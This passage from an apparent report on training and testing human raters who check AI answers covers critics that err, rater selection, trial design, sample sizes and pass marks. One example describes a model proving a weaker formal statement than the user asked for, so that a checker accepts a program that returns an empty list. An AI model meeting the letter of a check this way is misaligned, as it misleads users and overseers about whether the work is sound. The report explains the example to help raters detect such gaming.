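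Shi and colleagues had less success with routing. They tried 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures, and chose the best-performing rule for each. On average, the results were still 0.3 percentage points worse than the better of the people or the model alone. One likely reason is that the models' confidence was a weak guide to whether they were right. Given one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet was more confident in the right one about 73% of the time, and Gemini about 68%, where chance is 50%. Before routing real work, an organiser should use known-answer items to check that raters are more accurate than the AI on the items it is unsure about.

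When important answers may contain subtle flaws, the best default seems to be for raters to judge them before seeing the AI's critique. Raters can have search tools from the start, since these provide evidence without a verdict. Routing each case to either a person or the AI suits large volumes of similar work for which the AI's confidence has proved reliable. Agarwal and colleagues go further, concluding that unless radiologists can learn to weigh AI predictions properly, each case should usually go either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI help.

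### Practising with a critic that is sometimes wrong

Warnings alone don't seem to prepare raters for a critic's mistakes. The raters in the EduPanel experiment missed most of the planted errors, although they had instructions to verify the AI judge's scores. General skill doesn't seem to be enough either. In the study by Jain and colleagues, individual raters' accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in a later one. But in the later round, raters who saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence did worse on the doubtful sentences than raters without help.

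Letting raters practise on the critic's actual mistakes might work better. Jain and colleagues cite research by Pinski and colleagues suggesting that people and AI work together better when people have learned the strengths and weaknesses of each. None of the experiments described here tested such practice on raters, so the following exercise is an inference. It uses 40 answers, ten each of four kinds.

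| Answer | Critic | What the rater should do |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Finds the flaw | Confirm it and keep the comment |
| Flawed | Misses the flaw | Add it |
| Sound | Invents a problem | Delete the comment |
| Sound | Reports nothing | Pass the answer |

Raters give an initial verdict, read the critique, check its claims and then give a final verdict. They learn the right answer and where the critic went wrong only after that. The organiser should score the four kinds separately, because a rater who deletes every invented problem may still fail to add any that the critic missed.

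The critic is wrong on half of these answers, which is probably much more often than at work, so raters might learn to ignore it. A second session in which the critic makes mistakes at its usual rate would show whether they have. The examples should come from the critic that raters currently use, and the organiser should replace them when a new version makes different mistakes. It also makes sense to keep a small random group working without the critic, since a critic that helps new raters may stop helping them as they improve.

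### When a computer can check the answer

If a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step, so a rater adds little by rereading them. But the computer checks only that the proof establishes the statement as written, which may not be what the user wanted to prove.

Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts a list, with a formal proof that it works. The model proves that the output is always in ascending order, but not that it contains the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy the ordering condition, and a proof checker would accept the proof.

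Raters are more useful here if they compare the formal statement with the request, looking for missing conditions, extra assumptions and definitions that don't match a word's ordinary meaning. Practice items could pair a request with a formal statement that has a valid proof and is either faithful to the request or subtly different from it. Raters can sometimes find the difference by looking for a trivial answer, such as the empty list, that meets the formal statement but would be useless to the person who asked.

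## Selecting raters and testing whether the training worked

A rater has to know a formal language to compare a statement written in it with a user's request, and a short course can't teach that. Organisers therefore need to choose people who already have the knowledge the course leaves out. They also need to test whether the course made those people better at finding flaws, since some courses only make people more suspicious.

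### Choosing people who find rare targets

People differ greatly in how well they find rare targets. When Schwark and colleagues tested 40 people, three found none of the targets and eight found all of them. Peltier and Becker describe this result in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, where they examined whether short tests could identify good searchers in advance. They asked 141 students to look for a T among similar-looking Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. The students' hit rate minus their false-alarm rate averaged 0.40. Five measures helped predict this score.

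| Measure | What the students did | Correlation with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Search with frequent targets | Looked for the same T when half the displays had one | 0.67 |
| Visual working memory | Remembered the colours and positions of up to eight squares | 0.29 |
| Vigilance | Watched letters for 15 minutes and responded when an X followed an A | 0.29 |
| Attentional control | Located a square after an arrow that sometimes pointed the wrong way | 0.28 |
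| Extraversion | Answered a short personality questionnaire | −0.12 |

The five measures together explained about 52% of the variation between students. The search with frequent targets explained 45% by itself, so the other four added little. Students who did well on that search also raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare, so they seem to have been better at recognising a T, not just more willing to report one.

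If scores follow a bell curve, students who scored in the top quarter on the search with frequent targets would average about 0.58 on the search with rare ones. That is a large gain from a task of about 100 displays, but both searches used the same letters on the same day. The result supports testing applicants on a sample of the work, and doesn't suggest that a letter search would identify people who are good at checking AI answers.

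### General ability or subject knowledge

*Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* (Hättenschwiler, Merks and colleagues, 2019) compared 128 students with 112 professional baggage screeners. Both groups had a d′ of 1.0 on a letter search. On X-rays of bags, some with a gun or knife inside, the screeners scored 2.6 and the students 1.6 on a similar measure. The screeners did no better than the students on tests of visual ability, memory and speed, so their advantage on the X-rays probably came from knowledge of the job, gained through training and practice. Within each group, scores on the two tasks correlated at only about 0.35.

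Selecting people for an ability can still work when the ability is close to what the job requires. According to *Selecting police super-recognisers*, researchers tested the face recognition of more than 1,600 Australian police officers and chose 38. This group matched faces as accurately as groups of forensic experts. It isn't clear that a comparable general talent exists for finding flaws in text.

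Subject knowledge seems a safer basis for choosing raters. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), computer engineering students most often reported catching AI errors in code and technical topics, which they knew well. But applicants' own claims of expertise are a poor guide to their ability. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people had to decide whether "they" meant one person or several. Online workers who called themselves experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who didn't. Local students with relevant training were right 80.8% of the time. The recruitment site may not have defined expertise clearly.

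A work sample avoids this problem. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) required annotators to get at least 54 out of 60 answers right when identifying AI-written articles. Only one of the first five annotators met that standard. An organiser could start with a short subject test, then give those who pass about 40 answers to check, half of them flawed. The organiser could then hire the people with the highest d′.

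### Designing the trial

Testing raters before and after a course can make the training look effective when it has only made them more suspicious. Research on *Bad News*, an online game that teaches people to recognise misinformation by having them spread it, shows this problem. Players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game, and researchers took this as evidence that it worked. A later reanalysis of the data found that, in all but two cases, players had become more suspicious of headlines in general and no better at telling true from false.

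One of the exceptions was a study of 1,002 people in India, who saw different headlines before and after the game. Everyone saw the two sets in the same order, so the second set may simply have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) repeated the test in *Re-examining the bad news game* with 150 Indian participants and swapped the sets for about half of them. The chance that a participant would rate a random true headline above a random false one was about 73% before the game and 72% after it. Each test had only eight headlines, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

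The choice of test items can affect the result even in a large study. In an experiment with 968 players, *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* found that the game lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.20 standard deviations with one set of items but made no detectable difference with the other. An organiser with a large bank of items can draw each rater's tests at random, so that every item appears before the course for some raters and after it for others. No rater should see the same item twice.

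Random assignment matters just as much. *Solving the Border Control Problem* describes a study in which trained specialists beat students on all three face-matching tests, but beat untrained colleagues from their organisation on only one. The colleagues may have tried harder than the students. An organiser should recruit one pool of raters and use a computer to choose at random who takes the course first. The control group should spend the same paid time judging the same practice answers, without the lesson or the feedback. In some studies of *Bad News*, the control groups played Tetris, so they got no practice with headlines. Giving the control group a bogus lesson would also account for the extra effort that any course inspires.

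Each test might contain 80 answers, which takes two hours and 40 minutes.

| Answers | Number | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded flaws of types that the course covers | 10 | Whether raters learned what the course taught |
| Natural flaws of the same types | 10 | Whether the skill extends to the model's own mistakes |
| Flaws of types that the course leaves out, half seeded and half natural | 20 | Whether raters learned anything more general |
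| Sound answers | 40 | False alarms |

The flawed and sound answers should be similar in length. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people correctly rejected wrong answers about 25% of the time when the answers were short, 54% when they were medium-length and 31% when they were long. These estimates are imprecise, but a difference that large could hide the effect of a course.

The organiser should score raters' final verdicts, because raters don't always change their verdict when they notice a flaw. In the EduPanel experiment, Dong and colleagues found that teachers agreed less with planted errors than with sound AI scores, but seldom revised their own ratings.

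Both groups should take a third test about six weeks later, before the control group takes the course. The analysis should include everyone the computer assigned to each group, because if the weakest raters drop out of a demanding course, those who remain will look better than the control group even if they learned nothing.

### How many answers and raters

To estimate a hit rate p to within a margin w with 95% confidence, the number of flawed answers needed is about

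n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / w²

For a hit rate near 70% and a margin of 10 percentage points, n is 81. Dividing n by the prevalence gives the number of ordinary answers that would contain this many flaws, which is 81/0.02, or 4,050, at 2% prevalence. *Training of Field-Workers for Rapid Assessment of Scabies Prevalence* used the same method to plan a test of health workers, but 192 people were enough because about a quarter of them were likely to have scabies.

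One rater would need 135 hours to judge 4,050 answers at two minutes each, and experts would have to check all of them to find out which were flawed. The usual remedy is an enriched test, in which flaws are much more common than in raters' normal work. A test with 81 flawed and 81 sound answers takes less than five and a half hours.

Comparing two groups takes more judgments than measuring one hit rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂, each group needs about

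n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

judgments of flawed answers. For a rise from 60% to 70%, that is 353. The formula treats every judgment as independent, but a careful rater tends to do well on many answers. If each rater judges m flawed answers and the correlation between one rater's results is ρ, the organiser should multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 flawed answers per rater and a ρ of 0.05, n becomes about 688, so each group needs 35 raters. A trial of this size would reliably detect only a rise of about 12 points on the ten natural flaws alone.

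### From an enriched test to everyday work

Hit rates on an enriched test are usually too high. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) compared radiologists' hit rates on such a test with those in normal work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, which raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. The fourteen radiologists who shared the work didn't know which cases were part of the study. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a session of about three hours.

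| Setting | Cancers found | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday work, about 1% cancer | 70% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Test session, 50% cancer | 88% | 27% | 1.8 | −0.3 |

All six radiologists in the test session found seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed in the clinic. The test session differed from the clinic in prevalence, and the radiologists also knew it was an experiment. Raters who take a test also know they are being tested, so both differences are likely to make their scores too high.

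An enriched test can still help compare people. In *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual’s PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019), a study of 447 British mammogram readers, those who found many cancers at work had better test scores than those who found few and also raised many false alarms.

It is less certain that a test predicts who will improve. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* (Qenam, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the cancers that 41 Australian readers found at work in the two years before and the two years after their first test. On that test, the 28 who improved had a median hit rate of 92.5% and a median false-alarm rate of 33.5%, compared with 85% and 17% for the 13 who got worse. These medians give nearly the same d′ (1.9 and 2.0) but a very different c (−0.5 and 0), so the readers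 who improved had mainly been more willing to flag cases.

Chance may explain part of that pattern. The readers who improved went from 53 cancers per 10,000 women to 62, while the others went from 62 to 55. Unusually low or high figures in one period tend to move back toward the average in the next, even if people's skill stays the same. Without a control group, the study can't separate this effect from any benefit of the test.

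After the course, the organiser can measure performance at a realistic prevalence by adding probes to both groups' ordinary work. With 50 probes for every 1,000 answers, a rater who judges 150 items a day will see 20 probes in about three days. This adds a second comparison of the two groups under normal conditions for little extra work. The US medical regulator's guidance, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (FDA, 2022), likewise accepts that a full test in real conditions may be impractical when a disease is very rare.

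### Reading the results

Suppose that before the course, raters catch 60% of flaws and wrongly flag 15% of sound answers. The hypothetical results below show four possible outcomes after the course.

| Result after the course | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course, for comparison | 60% | 15% | 1.29 | 0.39 |
| Better discrimination | 78% | 10% | 2.05 | 0.25 |
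| More suspicion | 78% | 30% | 1.30 | −0.12 |
| Learned seeded flaws only: seeded flaws | 85% | 15% | 2.07 | 0.00 |
| Learned seeded flaws only: natural flaws | 60% | 15% | 1.29 | 0.39 |
| No change | 62% | 16% | 1.30 | 0.34 |

Raters can reach the same hit rate by getting better at telling flawed answers from sound ones or by becoming more suspicious of every answer. In a stream of 1,000 answers, 20 of them flawed, both groups would find about 16 of the flawed answers. But the raters who discriminate better would wrongly flag 98 sound answers, while the more suspicious raters would wrongly flag 294.

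When d′ rises, the criterion c can fall even though raters raise fewer false alarms, as in the row for better discrimination. This happens because c is measured from the crossing point, which moves further from the sound answers as d′ grows. The false-alarm rate shows more directly whether raters have become more suspicious of sound work.

Raters who improve only on seeded flaws have probably learned to recognise the edits. The course then needs more natural examples, and the organiser shouldn't use the seeded score as evidence of skill. If raters improve on natural flaws of the types they practised but not on the types the course left out, the training has worked but hasn't transferred. The course may still be worth keeping if it covers the most harmful flaws.

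It is not unusual for help that sounds sensible to make no difference. *Confirmation bias* (2025) gave people AI-written guidelines for researching whether a model's answers to specialist questions were right. The guidelines did not help overall, and in the study's first wave, people who had them did worse than the control group. The researchers suggest that following the guidelines may have distracted people from more useful checks.

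All these readings hold only if the control group's results stayed close to the first row. If both groups reach 78% and 10%, the improvement came from something they share, such as practice, and the lesson and feedback added nothing.

### Pass marks and retraining

A pass mark should limit both missed flaws and false alarms, because a rater could catch every flaw by flagging everything. For example, an organiser might require raters to find at least 70% of flaws and flag at most 15% of sound answers, with a higher detection rate for flaws that could cause serious harm. The right figures depend on how much harm each kind of error would do.

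Short tests misclassify many people. If a test has 20 flawed answers and the pass mark is 14, a rater who catches 60% of flaws on average will pass a quarter of the time, and one who catches 80% will fail about 9% of the time. With 81 flawed answers and a pass mark of 57, these error rates fall to about 4% and 1%. An organiser who can't run a long test can combine results from several short ones.

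Some programmes use a much shorter quiz. For *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), a study of AI feedback on fiction, annotators took a tutorial and then a quiz on three stories. Such a quiz can show whether people understood the task, but hardly how skilled they are. The researchers also checked annotators' work after every batch, removed the work of those who failed, and had others redo about 360 responses. Raters' judgments should be checked and replaced in the same way, since a model may otherwise learn from work the organiser already distrusts.

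Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest comparing raters with one another and flagging the 2.5% at each end of a measure such as severity. This is a good way to find unusual raters, but it flags about 5% of raters however good or bad the whole group is.

Before retraining a rater who scored low, the organiser should check which flaws the rater missed and whether they had opened the evidence, and give them a second test. A rater with a true hit rate of 70% will sometimes find only 11 flaws out of 20, and will find 14 on average the next time without retraining. If many raters fail, the organiser can retrain a randomly chosen half and compare the two halves on a new test before retraining the rest.

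### Keeping the test useful

Tests become outdated as models improve. In earlier research, super-recognisers detected StyleGAN2 faces at better than chance. When Gray and colleagues used faces from its successor, StyleGAN3, untrained super-recognisers performed at chance. A test using the older faces would have overstated how well they could detect the newer ones. When a new model arrives, the organiser should remove from the test any flaws the model no longer produces and add flaws that occur naturally in its outputs.

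New items make scores harder to compare over time. If the average hit rate falls from 75% to 65%, the raters may have become worse or the flaws may have become subtler. To find out which, the organiser can give some raters a mix of old and new items they haven't seen. If they still catch 75% of the old flaws, the new ones are harder to catch and the pass mark may need to change.

Raters whose pay depends on a test will also adapt to it. If they learn that half the answers are always flawed, they can keep flagging until they reach half, so the share of flawed answers should vary between tests. A test's content may also influence people's criterion. British mammogram readers take a set of 60 cases twice a year, and one optional set concentrated on harmless features that don't need further investigation. In *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening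 readers?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023), readers called fewer women back for further tests afterwards. A rater test made up mostly of good answers that look flawed could similarly make raters too reluctant to flag.

Raters may share answers or ask an AI model for help. A much higher hit rate on items used for months than on equally difficult new ones suggests a leak. Raters who use AI tools in their work should have the same tools in the test. If they don't use such tools, someone should supervise the test. The best check is to compare test results with results on probes in everyday work. If test scores rise for a year but the hit rate on probes doesn't, raters have probably become better only at the test.

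### What a developer should publish

A developer might announce that its raters are trained experts who score 95% on a quality test. If few of the answers in that test are flawed, someone who passes everything could score higher. Outsiders need more detail to judge such a claim:

- how the developer selected the raters, how many took the course, and how many failed or left
- what the course taught, how long it lasted and what the control group did
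- the number of test answers, the share with flaws, the types of flaw, the model that wrote them, and how experts verified them
- hit and false-alarm rates for both groups, before the course, after it and weeks later, with margins of error
- separate results for natural flaws, seeded flaws and types that the course left out
- the hit rate on probes in everyday work, with the time and tools that raters had

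The FDA's rules for software that marks possible abnormalities on medical scans are a useful model for testing rater training. The FDA requires companies to describe testing methods that they specified in advance, and to test enough cases from important groups to give a margin of error for each. A developer that chose its main measure after seeing the results could report whichever type of flaw raters happened to get better at detecting.

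Publishing the current test items would ruin the test, but the developer can release retired items and let an independent evaluator check a random sample of the current ones. The evaluator could also give a random sample of working raters a small set of answers containing flaws the developer has never seen, without telling the raters which answers are part of the check.
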